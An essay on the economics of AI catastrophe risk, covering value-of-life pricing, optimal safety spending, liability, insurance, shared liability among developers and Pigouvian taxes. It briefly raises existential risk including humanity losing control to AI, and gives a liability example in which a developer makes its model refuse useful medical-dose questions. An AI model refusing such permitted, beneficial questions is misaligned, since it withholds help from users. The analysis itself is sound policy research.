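Both scenarios count only lost output and leave out deaths, distress and lost privacy. The omission matters little for a payments failure, but Lloyd's (2024) uses the same measure for a hypothetical pandemic, which it says could cost $13.6 trillion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts American deaths from Covid-19 at 1.3 million. At $13 million per statistical life, those deaths come to $16.9 trillion, more than Lloyd's average estimate of lost output for the whole world. Many of the victims were old, so valuing remaining years of life instead would give a lower total.

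Almost all of a loss on this scale would fall on people other than the principal. If Sybil were worth $200 billion, it could bear at most about 4% of the $4.5 trillion.

### Pricing a small risk to a whole country

An analyst can value the risk of deaths from a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. The value of a statistical life still applies as long as each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe is small.

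Suppose an AI system exposes all 340 million Americans to a 0.1% risk of death. On average 340,000 of them die. At $13 million per statistical life, the risk costs $13,000 per person, or about $4.4 trillion in total.

For a developer worth $800 billion, a 0.1% risk that the same event would destroy the company has an expected cost of $800 million. If the company also counts the lives of its 10,000 employees as its own loss, ten expected deaths add $130 million, for a total of $930 million. The expected cost to Americans is about 4,750 times as large, excluding people in other countries and future generations.

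The $4.4 trillion is probably somewhat too high as a measure of what Americans would pay. Shulman and Thornley note that researchers often ask about a risk of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the risk here. Someone who would pay $1,300 to remove that smaller risk might not pay $13,000 to remove the larger one, because each payment leaves less money for the next. The developer's figure has a similar weakness, since it assumes the owners would pay nothing extra to avoid a small chance of ruin.

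### Why certain death has no such price

Multiplying $13 million by all 340 million Americans gives $4,420 trillion, about 150 years of American output. This number does not measure the cost of killing everyone, because it would mean that each person would pay $13 million to escape certain death, and hardly anyone has that much.

For tiny risks of death, people would pay about as much to avoid the risk as they would accept to run it, but the two amounts diverge as the risk grows. Someone who can raise $2 million in total might pay $13 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, or accept $13 to run it. Scaling that figure up to certain death gives $13 million, but the same person could pay at most $2 million to avoid certain death and might refuse any sum to accept it, since money would be of little use after death.

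The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made a similar point, which *The Black Hole Case* (2009) discusses when considering fears that a physics experiment could destroy the Earth. Posner observed that people might demand an infinite sum to face a one-in-two risk of death, and conjectured that they might demand nothing to face a minuscule one. *The Black Hole Case* objects that the cost of a death doesn't depend on how people react to the odds, and that their demands show only that people are irrational about risk.

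The objection is persuasive for minuscule risks. If a billion people each ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death, about a thousand of them still die. It is less persuasive for large risks, because someone who refuses every offer to accept a 50% chance of death isn't making a mistake. An analyst estimating the cost of a catastrophe should therefore price the small risk directly, rather than put a price on everyone's death and multiply it by the probability, because there is no evidence for that price.

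### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to government policy. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% per decade. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least five-ninths of humanity, so an American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

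They list measures that the US government could take, such as vaccine research, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume the whole package lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation then used, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion today, still well above the cost.

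All of these choices are unfavourable to the package. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit exceeds $8 trillion, over twenty times the cost. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if future people are given no weight.

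The assumed reduction in risk is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgement about measures that nobody has tested against such an event. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures. The package breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.062 percentage points on their least favourable assumptions, or by 0.025 on the more favourable ones.

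The death toll from AI is also uncertain. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. That could happen without five billion deaths, for example if people permanently lost control of their future. Treating all of Ord's 10% as mass death therefore overstates the expected number of deaths, unless catastrophes without mass death are rare.

A country, like a company, may reject a worthwhile safety measure when others share the benefit. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not fund it alone. It would be worth funding jointly if other countries valued their own benefit at more than the remaining $354 billion and agreed to pay it.

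### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones asks how much of its income a society should give up to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. His baseline assumes a single moment of danger ten years from now, with a 1% chance that everyone dies. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. If society spends a share s of GDP each year for ten years, the remaining risk is

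0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(10s).

One model compares the consumption people give up now with the extra chance this gives them of living out their remaining years. It assumes that a life is worth $10 million, about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations.

Jones finds that the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% each year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. To allow for uncertainty, he ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The average best share was 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best share is zero.

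A simple check casts doubt on these percentages. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $88,000 and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equations in Jones's draft of March 2025 appear to include the benefit of ten years of spending but subtract only one year of lost consumption. If both the benefit and the cost cover ten years, the baseline doesn't justify spending even 1% of GDP, which would cost each person $5,600 and remove risk worth about $3,300.

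The case for large spending then depends on a higher risk or more effective measures. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, spending 1% of GDP would remove risk worth about $17,000 per person, three times the amount spent. The survey gives some reason to take the 5% figure seriously, though its answers are opinions, not measured frequencies.

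Others have questioned the inputs. A reader commenting on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), a forum post about Jones's work, asks how much risk reduction a dollar would buy and worries that a large increase in funding could make matters worse. Jones includes effectiveness in his model, but he assumes its value and never lets it fall below zero, so he did not test the case where a programme increases the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans, without considering what incentives it would have to help or harm them. If those incentives made harm unlikely, the calculation would start from a smaller risk.

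Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach more extreme results. They ask what share of consumption society would give up every year, forever, to make a future with very powerful AI safe. With their preferred assumptions about risk aversion, society would give up almost all of its consumption to avoid extinction. Even with the low risk estimate they attribute to Yann LeCun, it would give up at least 10%. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". However, these figures are the most society would pay for certain safety, which is different from what it should spend. A willingness to pay 10% would not justify spending 10% if no amount of money could make AI safe.

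Jones's calculation is "selfish" only in that it ignores future generations. It adds up the benefit to everyone alive, as if one person decided for the whole population. A developer deciding alone would count almost none of that benefit, and Jones says that what AI laboratories do clearly has huge externalities.

### Several catastrophes at once

Jones and the other economists who study AI risk mostly value it separately from other risks. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can give the wrong answer when society faces several large dangers.

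Suppose a catastrophe is certain to halve consumption at some future date. With a common assumption about how much more a dollar matters to poorer people, society would give up 33% of its consumption, both now and at that date, to prevent it. If a second, independent catastrophe will halve consumption again, society would give up 40% to prevent just one of them, because a loss hurts more when people are already poorer. It would give up 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% reached by adding the two 40% values.

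Suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each is worth preventing when considered alone, since 35% is less than 40%. But once society has prevented one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than the cost. People are therefore better off if society prevents exactly one than if it prevents neither or both.

In Martin and Pindyck's general model, preventing catastrophe i costs a share τᵢ of consumption, and society would give up at most wᵢ to prevent it. They convert both shares into changes in welfare:

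Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1,

where η, which is greater than 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the highest

(1 + sum of the Bᵢ) / product of the (1 + Kᵢ).

Because benefits add while costs multiply, governments can't simply start with the most valuable project and work down the list. In one example, the first of three projects has a benefit (B) of 1 and a cost (K) of 0.5, and the other two each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. If society can choose only one, the first is best, with a score of 1.33. All three together score 1.37, but the second and third without the first score 1.41.

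These results matter less for cheap measures. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year, or 0.14% of American GDP, so paying for it barely changes what the next dollar is worth. Martin and Pindyck warn that many small projects can add up to a large one, but their argument is unlikely to overturn the case for a single package with benefits well above its cost. It is a much stronger objection to spending a tenth of all consumption on AI alone, because measures against pandemics and nuclear war would need the same money. When η equals 1, testing each project separately gives the right answer for projects of any size.

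Their model also describes catastrophes that make survivors poorer and may happen again, whereas extinction can happen only once and leaves nobody to spend what other projects saved.

### When the worst cases dominate

Martin and Pindyck assume that people know how often catastrophes happen. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, drops that assumption. Past data are consistent with several models of the world, including some in which terrible outcomes are fairly likely. Averaging over those models produces a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. New data narrow the possibilities but don't remove the fat tail.

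Suppose η is 2. Welfare then falls by 9 units if a catastrophe cuts consumption to a tenth, by 99 if to a hundredth, and by 999 if to a thousandth. The table multiplies each loss by its probability, first with a fat tail and then with a thin one.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of welfare | Fat tail: chance | Expected loss | Thin tail: chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
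| One-hundredth | 99 | 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.01% | 0.0099 |
| One-thousandth | 999 | 0.01% | 0.0999 | 0.0001% | 0.000999 |

With the thin tail, the total settles near 0.1 no matter how many rows the table has. With the fat tail, each extra row adds about 0.1, so the expected loss has no limit. Weitzman called a general result of this kind the "dismal theorem". If it holds, cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer, because any reduction in the risk seems worth any cost.

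The climate economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only "under limited conditions" on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. The example supports him, since the total is finite with the thin tail and, if η is 1, with the fat tail too. When η is 1, each further tenfold fall in consumption adds the same loss of welfare, while its probability keeps shrinking. Data on ordinary events can't show which tail is right, because both columns have the same first row.

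An AI accident cannot kill more people than are alive. The expected loss to people alive today may therefore be finite, but it depends on the value placed on everyone's death, and there is no market evidence for the value of certain death. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. His basic point is useful even if the expected loss is finite. In the fat-tailed example, an analyst who ignores outcomes with a probability below 1% leaves out two-thirds of the expected loss in the three rows shown, and more if the table continues.

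### Later years and people who are never born

Economists discount future costs because money invested today grows and people prefer to have good things sooner. Over a decade, using a rate of 2% instead of 7% changes the present value by less than a factor of two. Shulman and Thornley's benefit of $1.27 trillion in ten years is worth $646 billion today at 7%, $945 billion at 3% and $1.04 trillion at 2%. Over a century, the same change in rate makes a difference of more than a factor of 100. A loss of $1 trillion in a hundred years is worth about $1.2 billion today at 7%, $52 billion at 3% and $138 billion at 2%.

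The case for discounting is strongest for money. A government that can earn 3% a year needs to set aside only $52 billion now to pay a bill of $1 trillion in a century. But investing money does not bring people back to life, and a death in a hundred years is as bad for the person who dies as a death today. Someone who accepts that argument might discount lives at a low rate or not at all. Defenders of discounting can answer that a government that gives every future century the same weight as this one could ask people now for almost unlimited sacrifices.

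The discount rate matters most when the estimate also counts people who would never be born. Suppose the 0.1% risk to Americans is a risk of extinction, and that without the catastrophe a new generation of 340 million would be born every thirty years. The table values each of their lives at $13 million, discounted to today. This value is an assumption, because people who don't exist have no willingness to pay.

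| Value of removing the risk ($ trillion) | Discount rate 7% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living Americans only | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Plus one future generation | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| Plus a hundred future generations | 5.1 | 7.5 | 17.1 | 446 |

Counting future people hardly changes the total at a discount rate of 7%, but at 0% they make up 99% of it, and the total grows with every generation the analyst adds. *The Black Hole Case* points out that the Earth has roughly five billion years left before the Sun destroys it, so there is no obvious point at which to stop adding generations.

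Some philosophers argue that preventing a good life is a loss comparable to ending one, which makes extinction far worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Others reply that a person who never exists has not lost anything. Shulman and Thornley don't take a side, but they argue that a government acting on the first view would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies. Because voters would reject this, Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments base their decisions on the benefits to people alive today, plus whatever those people are willing to pay for the sake of future generations.

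Their argument is about what a democracy can do and does not settle what extinction would cost. One can also think that ending humanity would be especially bad without accepting unlimited sacrifice to prevent it. Jones models a modest version of this view by counting one future generation, as large as the present one, and valuing each life in it at twice the remaining life of an average living American. This raises the best share of GDP to spend on prevention from 15.8% to 29.5%. Both percentages look too high, but the direction of the change is right.

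### What holds under all these assumptions

The cost to Americans is about 4,750 times the cost to the developer. This ratio does not depend on the probability of the accident, because a risk ten times smaller divides both costs by ten. The discount rate does not affect the ratio either, because both losses would happen at the same time. Counting foreigners or unborn people can only raise the ratio.

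A lower value of life reduces the ratio, but nearly all of the loss from any accident that threatens the whole population still falls on people other than the developer. The ratio is about 2,700 at $7 million per life and about 670 at $1.6 million, the purely economic cost of a road death in 2019. The two costs would be equal only if a statistical life were worth about $2,350.

The system's benefits may be spread just as widely, so this doesn't settle whether anyone should build it. If an AI system cut every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, the gain would also be worth $4.4 trillion, and the developer would probably receive only a small part of it. Jones reports that in his earlier work, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality.

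None of the methods gives a reliable figure for how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, but small sums are easier to justify than large ones. Shulman and Thornley's package includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, counting only American lives, that spending is justified if its chance of preventing a global catastrophe within the decade is more than about 1 in 65,000. A higher value of life or a lower discount rate lowers the required chance. Someone who expects the spending to make AI more dangerous should oppose it under any of these assumptions.

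## How does the gap distort precaution, and can liability or insurance correct it?

A developer deciding how carefully to test an AI system compares the cost of more careful testing with the losses it would prevent. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will stop testing too early whenever an accident would hurt others much more than it would hurt the developer.

### Three levels of care

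In economics, the best level of precaution is the one that minimises

c + p(c) × L,

where c is the cost of precaution, p(c) is the probability of an accident at that level of precaution, and L is the loss if the accident happens. The principal and society face the same c and p(c), but L is different for each.

Suppose a developer, here the principal, plans to release a system that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A $20 million safety programme would cut the chance to 0.4%, and a $120 million programme would cut it to 0.1%. The developer can lose at most $10 billion, which is everything it owns. A catastrophe would cost society, including the developer, $200 billion. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

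| Spending on safety | Chance of accident | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost | Society's expected loss | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 40 | 60 | 800 | 820 |
| 120 | 0.1% | 10 | 130 | 200 | 320 |

The developer chooses the $20 million programme. Society would be $500 million better off on average with the $120 million one.

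The more expensive programme costs $100 million more than the cheaper one and lowers the risk by another 0.3 percentage points. The extra spending is worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than $100 million / 0.003 = $33.3 billion in the accident. The developer would lose only $10 billion, so a remedy has to make it act as if it would lose at least $23.3 billion more. The remedy can produce the right level of care without charging the developer for the whole $190 billion gap.

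The charge on the developer must be more accurate to correct the decision whether to release the system at all. If the release is worth $200 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else, the developer expects to gain $140 million with the cheaper programme, while society would lose $620 million. With the more expensive programme, society would still lose $120 million, but the developer would go ahead because it would gain $70 million.

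When the gap is negative, the developer can take too much care. If the same accident cost the developer $10 billion but society only $2 billion, because rivals gained most of what the developer lost, the developer would still buy the $20 million programme, even though it would reduce society's expected losses by only $12 million.

### How widely firms deploy AI

Choi studies how much AI a firm should deploy, using the multiplier e, the amount others lose for each dollar the firm loses. In the model, a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment increases output, with diminishing returns, but gives attackers more ways in. More capable AI does more useful work, but firms also give it wider access to their data and systems, so a breach does more damage.

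If breaches are costly enough for security to be worth buying, the firm's best level of deployment is

θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ),

where θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the firm is organised to use it, and λ is how severe a breach would be for a given capability and deployment. To find the best level for society, Choi replaces λ with (1 + e)λ.

With θ = 2, μ = 2 and λ = 1.25, the firm deploys 1.84 units of AI and spends 0.58 on security for each unit. If others lose as much as the firm does (e = 1), the best levels for society are 0.53 units and 1.24 per unit. The firm therefore deploys more than three times as much AI as it should and spends less than half as much as it should on securing each unit. A regulator that can limit deployment but can't control security should set the limit at only 0.26 units, because each unit is less well protected than it would be at society's best level.

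Choi proves that counting external breach losses never raises the socially best level of deployment. This follows almost directly from the model's assumption that social welfare is the firm's profit minus outsiders' losses, which means nobody outside the firm can benefit from its AI. If each unit of AI deployed also brought outsiders a benefit of b, the best level for society would rise by b. In the example, the firm would deploy too little AI once b exceeded 1.31.

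The model also produces what Choi calls a deployment paradox, in which better AI leads a firm to use less of it. With μ = 2 and λ = 2, the firm deploys 1.50 units at a capability of 0.5, 1.00 at a capability of 2, and 1.34 at a capability of 4. Deployment falls at first because the extra damage from breaches grows faster than the extra output. When there are external losses, the best level of deployment for society keeps falling for longer than the firm's does. With λ = 1.25 and e = 1, the firm starts to expand once capability passes 1.25, but the best level for society falls until capability reaches 2.5. Between those points, an improvement in AI leads the firm to expand deployment when it should reduce it.

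The paradox disappears if firms can use more capable AI without giving it wider access. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. That suggests many firms could reduce access without losing much output, but it doesn't support the model's assumption that access grows with capability. Like e, λ is only illustrative, so the model can't be used to determine how much AI any actual industry should use.

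### Could the victims pay for more care?

Contracts can correct some of these choices without any new law. In the precaution example, the $120 million programme reduces other people's expected losses by 0.3% of $190 billion, or $570 million. The developer would adopt it for a payment of $70 million, the difference between its total costs under the two programmes. If a single payments network would bear the whole $190 billion loss, it could pay the developer $100 million to adopt the programme, and both would gain.

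Many of the people an accident hurts have dealings with the company that caused it. CrowdStrike's business customers could have tried to negotiate a higher limit on damages, and Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities. In such cases, a new charge on the developer may duplicate terms the parties have already agreed and priced.

Contracts are much less useful when the loss is spread over many strangers. If 190 million people would each lose $1,000, the better programme is worth only $3 to each of them, which wouldn't pay for the time needed to read a contract. Each person would also prefer the others to pay. Some, like the hotel in the booking example, wouldn't know that the AI system existed.

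### What ordinary liability can do

Liability, which makes the developer pay for the harm it causes, is the most familiar way to bring its losses closer to society's. If an accident destroyed nothing the developer owned and no court made it pay, it would spend nothing on safety. Full liability puts the $10 billion it owns at risk, so it buys the $20 million programme. But liability can't make it buy the $120 million programme, because it has nothing more to lose.

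The law also leaves out some harms that a developer could afford to pay for. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that in the United States the only accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers is for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. In negligence cases, courts are reluctant to award damages for purely emotional harm or purely financial loss. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have to bear the loss.

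The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers bear more of the cost. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. The directive covers injuries and damage to personal property and data. It doesn't give businesses a claim, so the hotel would still have to bear its losses or recover them on another legal basis.

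American legal scholars disagree about whether developers should pay for harm even when they were careful, a rule known as strict liability. Gabriel Weil supports it for the most dangerous AI. He argues that a negligence claim fails if nobody knows how to make a system safe, because the developer didn't omit any reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can treat the release itself as careless, as it can with a drug too dangerous for anyone to take. He found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

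Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better than strict liability when an accident could bankrupt the developer. A developer that would lose everything anyway gains nothing under strict liability by making the accident less severe, whereas a negligence rule lets it avoid liability by taking enough care.

He illustrates this with a developer that owns $5 billion and might do $200 billion of harm. Spending $10 million on safety cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, spending $50 million cuts it to 0.5%, and spending $200 million cuts it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer spends $10 million and faces a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion, for a total expected cost of $60 million. If courts instead require $50 million of safety spending, the developer is better off spending it and owing nothing for an accident.

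Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would also give the developer a significant incentive to buy the $200 million programme, but his numbers don't support this. With no precautions, the developer expects to lose only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it would do better to ignore the requirement and risk bankruptcy. Negligence fails for the same reason in the main example, where the $120 million programme costs twice as much as the $20 million one plus the loss the developer would still expect with it.

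### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

Weil also proposes a way to charge developers for risking a catastrophe that none of them could pay for. A court can't collect enough after such a catastrophe, but it may be able to collect after a smaller accident with the same cause. He would therefore add punitive damages to the compensation for the smaller accident.

Suppose an accident that does $100 million of harm is ten times as likely as the catastrophe at every level of care. Its probability is 10% with no precautions, 4% with the $20 million programme and 1% with the $120 million programme. If the developer has to pay $3 billion after the smaller accident, its expected total cost is $180 million with the $20 million programme and $160 million with the $120 million programme, so it now chooses the more expensive one. If a court underestimates the gap and awards only $2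 billion, the expected totals are $140 million and $150 million respectively, and the developer keeps the cheaper programme.

Charging the developer for the whole gap would take about $19 billion per accident, but a court could collect at most the $10 billion the developer owns. If it collected that much, the developer's expected total cost with the better programme would be $230 million, compared with about $321 million for society, so the developer would still release some systems whose benefits are smaller than their costs.

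The developer might also prevent small accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose a $15 million filter reduces the chance of the small accident from 4% to 0.5%, and the developer adds it to the cheaper programme. With a $3 billion award, the expected cost of the combination falls to $90 million, well below the $160 million cost of the better programme, but the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.4%.

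Weil proposes basing damages on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A court would then need to estimate the size of the gap, the probability of the catastrophe and the connection between the two accidents. If catastrophes come without smaller accidents first, courts will have no earlier case in which to award these damages.

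American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. He therefore thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his proposal.

### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay its victims in full, other developers pay the rest. Each would pay a share based on how risky it is, as estimated from measures such as its computing power use and AI revenue. The idea comes from US state guaranty associations, in which insurers cover the claims of a member that fails.

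Suppose there are five other developers, each worth $10 billion, who together would have to pay up to $50 billion towards the catastrophe. If the first developer moves from the $20 million programme to the $120 million one, the other five's expected payments fall from $200 million to $50 million. They could pay the first developer the $70 million it needs and still save $80 million. But each saves only $30 million before contributing, so at least three have to contribute, and each would rather leave the payment to the others.

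Friedman hopes that such shared exposure would lead developers to agree on safety practices, hire outside auditors and share tools for controlling AI. The law might need to exempt these agreements from competition rules. He also thinks the scheme would reduce the pressure on developers to cut corners to stay ahead, because a rival's carelessness would now cost them money.

One objection is moral hazard, because a developer might take more risk if its rivals will pay. Friedman would limit this by making the responsible developer use up its own assets first. That keeps the developer's incentive to be careful from getting weaker but doesn't strengthen it, because the developer in the example still loses at most $10 billion. Any improvement has to come from its rivals.

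Rivals can press for a better programme only if they know which programme a developer uses. Developers compete partly by keeping their methods secret, and I think this secrecy is a more serious problem than moral hazard.

Mistakes about the size of the gap also matter. If rivals think the catastrophe would leave them only $20 billion to pay, they will expect the better programme to save them $60 million, less than the $70 million it would cost to persuade the developer. If the formula gives revenue too much weight, a careful developer with many customers pays too much and a reckless one with few customers pays too little.

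The scheme also depends on a court first holding someone liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Even then, the six developers in the example could pay only $60 billion of a $200 billion loss, or less if the catastrophe reduced the value of the whole industry.

### When insurers reduce risk

Compulsory insurance would commit an insurer's own money to compensating victims. If the developer must buy $50 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is $200 million with the $20 million programme and $50 million with the $120 million one. The developer still risks its own $10 billion, because the harm exceeds the cover.

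| Spending on safety ($ million) | Premium based on care | Developer's total cost | Flat premium | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 600 | 200 | 300 |
| 20 | 200 | 260 | 200 | 260 |
| 120 | 50 | 180 | 200 | 330 |

The developer chooses the best programme if the insurer rewards it for doing so, but keeps the $20 million programme if the premium is flat. If the accident could do at most $50 billion of harm, the policy would cover all of it, and a developer paying a flat premium would have no reason to take any care.

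*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard the policy creates. An insurer can charge risky customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or make them pay part of each loss. It can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. But insurers have failed in some industries, for example by underpricing policies to win customers or by encouraging customers to comply superficially and hide information.

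According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers can do the most good where other pressures are weak. Customers put little pressure on a developer to prevent a catastrophe that would harm strangers, and the developer may underestimate that risk or expect never to pay for it.

For AI, the article recommends requiring insurance only for a few large developers, and only against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, preferably as a mutual owned by the developers it insures. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone, since the developer would then still bear the risk. The author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC and so has an interest in such insurance, although a single mutual would leave less room for commercial insurers.

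The main obstacle is the amount of cover needed. A policy would have to pay at least $23.3 billion to make the $120 million programme worthwhile for the developer in the example. That is far more than insurers now offer, and the same accident could bankrupt an insurer with too little money of its own. An insurer's interest in prevention also ends at the policy limit, so one that covers losses up to $50 billion has no financial reason to keep a $100 billion loss from growing to $200 billion.

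The insurer also needs good estimates of the accident probabilities. If it underestimates every probability tenfold, the more expensive programme reduces the premium by only $15 million, and the developer goes back to the cheaper one. If it overestimates every probability tenfold, the developer's lowest total cost rises to $630 million, almost twice society's cost of $320 million, and some useful systems would never reach the market.

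### A tax on the expected harm

The government collects a tax before any accident, so the tax isn't limited by what a developer can pay after a catastrophe. Economists call a tax on an external cost a Pigouvian tax. In the example, the tax would equal the probability of the accident multiplied by the $190 billion gap.

The tax would be $1.9 billion with no precautions, $760 million with the $20 million programme and $190 million with the $120 million programme. Adding the developer's other costs gives totals of $2 billion, $820 million and $320 million, which equal the costs to society. The developer would therefore choose the $120 million programme, which has the lowest total cost. If it also received all the benefits of its system, it would release the system only when society gained.

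To set this tax, the government has to know how much each programme reduces the risk. A flat tax of $190 million would leave the developer's costs at $290 million, $250 million and $320 million, so it would still choose the $20 million programme. A tax on revenue or computing power has the same weakness if it doesn't fall when the developer takes more care. Such a tax can reduce how much AI companies deploy without making each system safer.

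The tax should cover only the gap between an accident's total social cost and what the developer already pays, because a developer that has to compensate its victims would otherwise pay twice for the same harm. The tax therefore has to change whenever changes in liability law, or in the developer's wealth or insurance, shift who pays.

Misestimating the gap distorts the decision to release more than the choice of programme. If the government values the gap at $25 billion instead of $190 billion, the developer still chooses the $120 million programme, because that choice requires a value of only $23.3 billion. But the developer then expects a total cost of only $155 million, so it releases a system worth $200 million that costs society $320 million.

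If the government overestimates the gap at $1.9 trillion, the developer also chooses the right programme, but its total cost rises to $2.03 billion. The developer then abandons a system worth $500 million, and society loses the $180 million it would have gained on average.

### Benefits that the developer does not receive

These remedies can also deter too much because a developer rarely receives all the benefits of its product. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose the answers cause $1 million of harm and are worth $3 million in total, of which the developer receives $500,000. Society gains a net $2 million, but under strict liability the developer would lose $500,000, so it would make the model refuse to answer.

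Under a negligence rule, the developer pays nothing if a court decides that giving the answers was reasonable. This produces the right result only if the court weighs the benefits and harms correctly. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the threat of a lawsuit may also stop a cautious developer from giving useful answers, but he thinks judges can reduce this danger by dismissing weak claims early.

If a business closes because it can't pay for the harm it does, its users lose their $2.5 million share of the benefit. Supporters of strict liability who reply that such a business should close leave out this loss. Weil and Shavell have a better answer, which is to make the developer pay for the harm and have the government subsidise the benefit.

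Ramakrishnan doubts that a general subsidy would work. A $10 million grant to the developer wouldn't change the $500,000 it loses by allowing the medical answers, so it would accept the grant and still make the model refuse. The government would need to pay the developer specifically for allowing the answers, and do the same for many other uses of AI. He thinks this would take more expertise than governments are likely to have.

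This problem applies to decisions about whether to release a system and what to let it do. It is a much weaker objection to precautions that cost money but leave the product equally useful. If the system in the main example brought the public $1 billion of benefits, that might justify releasing it, but it wouldn't justify choosing the $20 million programme over the $120 million one, because the public would receive the benefits with either programme.

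### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Fear of lawsuits can discourage a developer from looking for dangers and from publishing what it learns after an accident. Ramakrishnan notes that test results may show the developer knew of a danger, which would help victims seek punitive damages. He thinks this disincentive is especially troubling for AI because the companies building the most advanced systems have much of the expertise needed to understand their risks.

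The same concern can affect how a developer releases a model. If users reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can keep records that help victims trace an attack to the model. Tracing is harder if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer could prefer publication for this reason even when it makes misuse more likely. Weil's punitive damages would strengthen this incentive, since a $100 million accident could cost the developer $3 billion if victims proved what had caused it.

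Testing can help a developer in court too. When a family sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, the company cited its safety testing as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's evidence comes mainly from lawsuits over toxic substances and other dangerous products, not from a measured fall in testing by AI developers. It gives good reason to expect developers to test less, but it doesn't show how much less.

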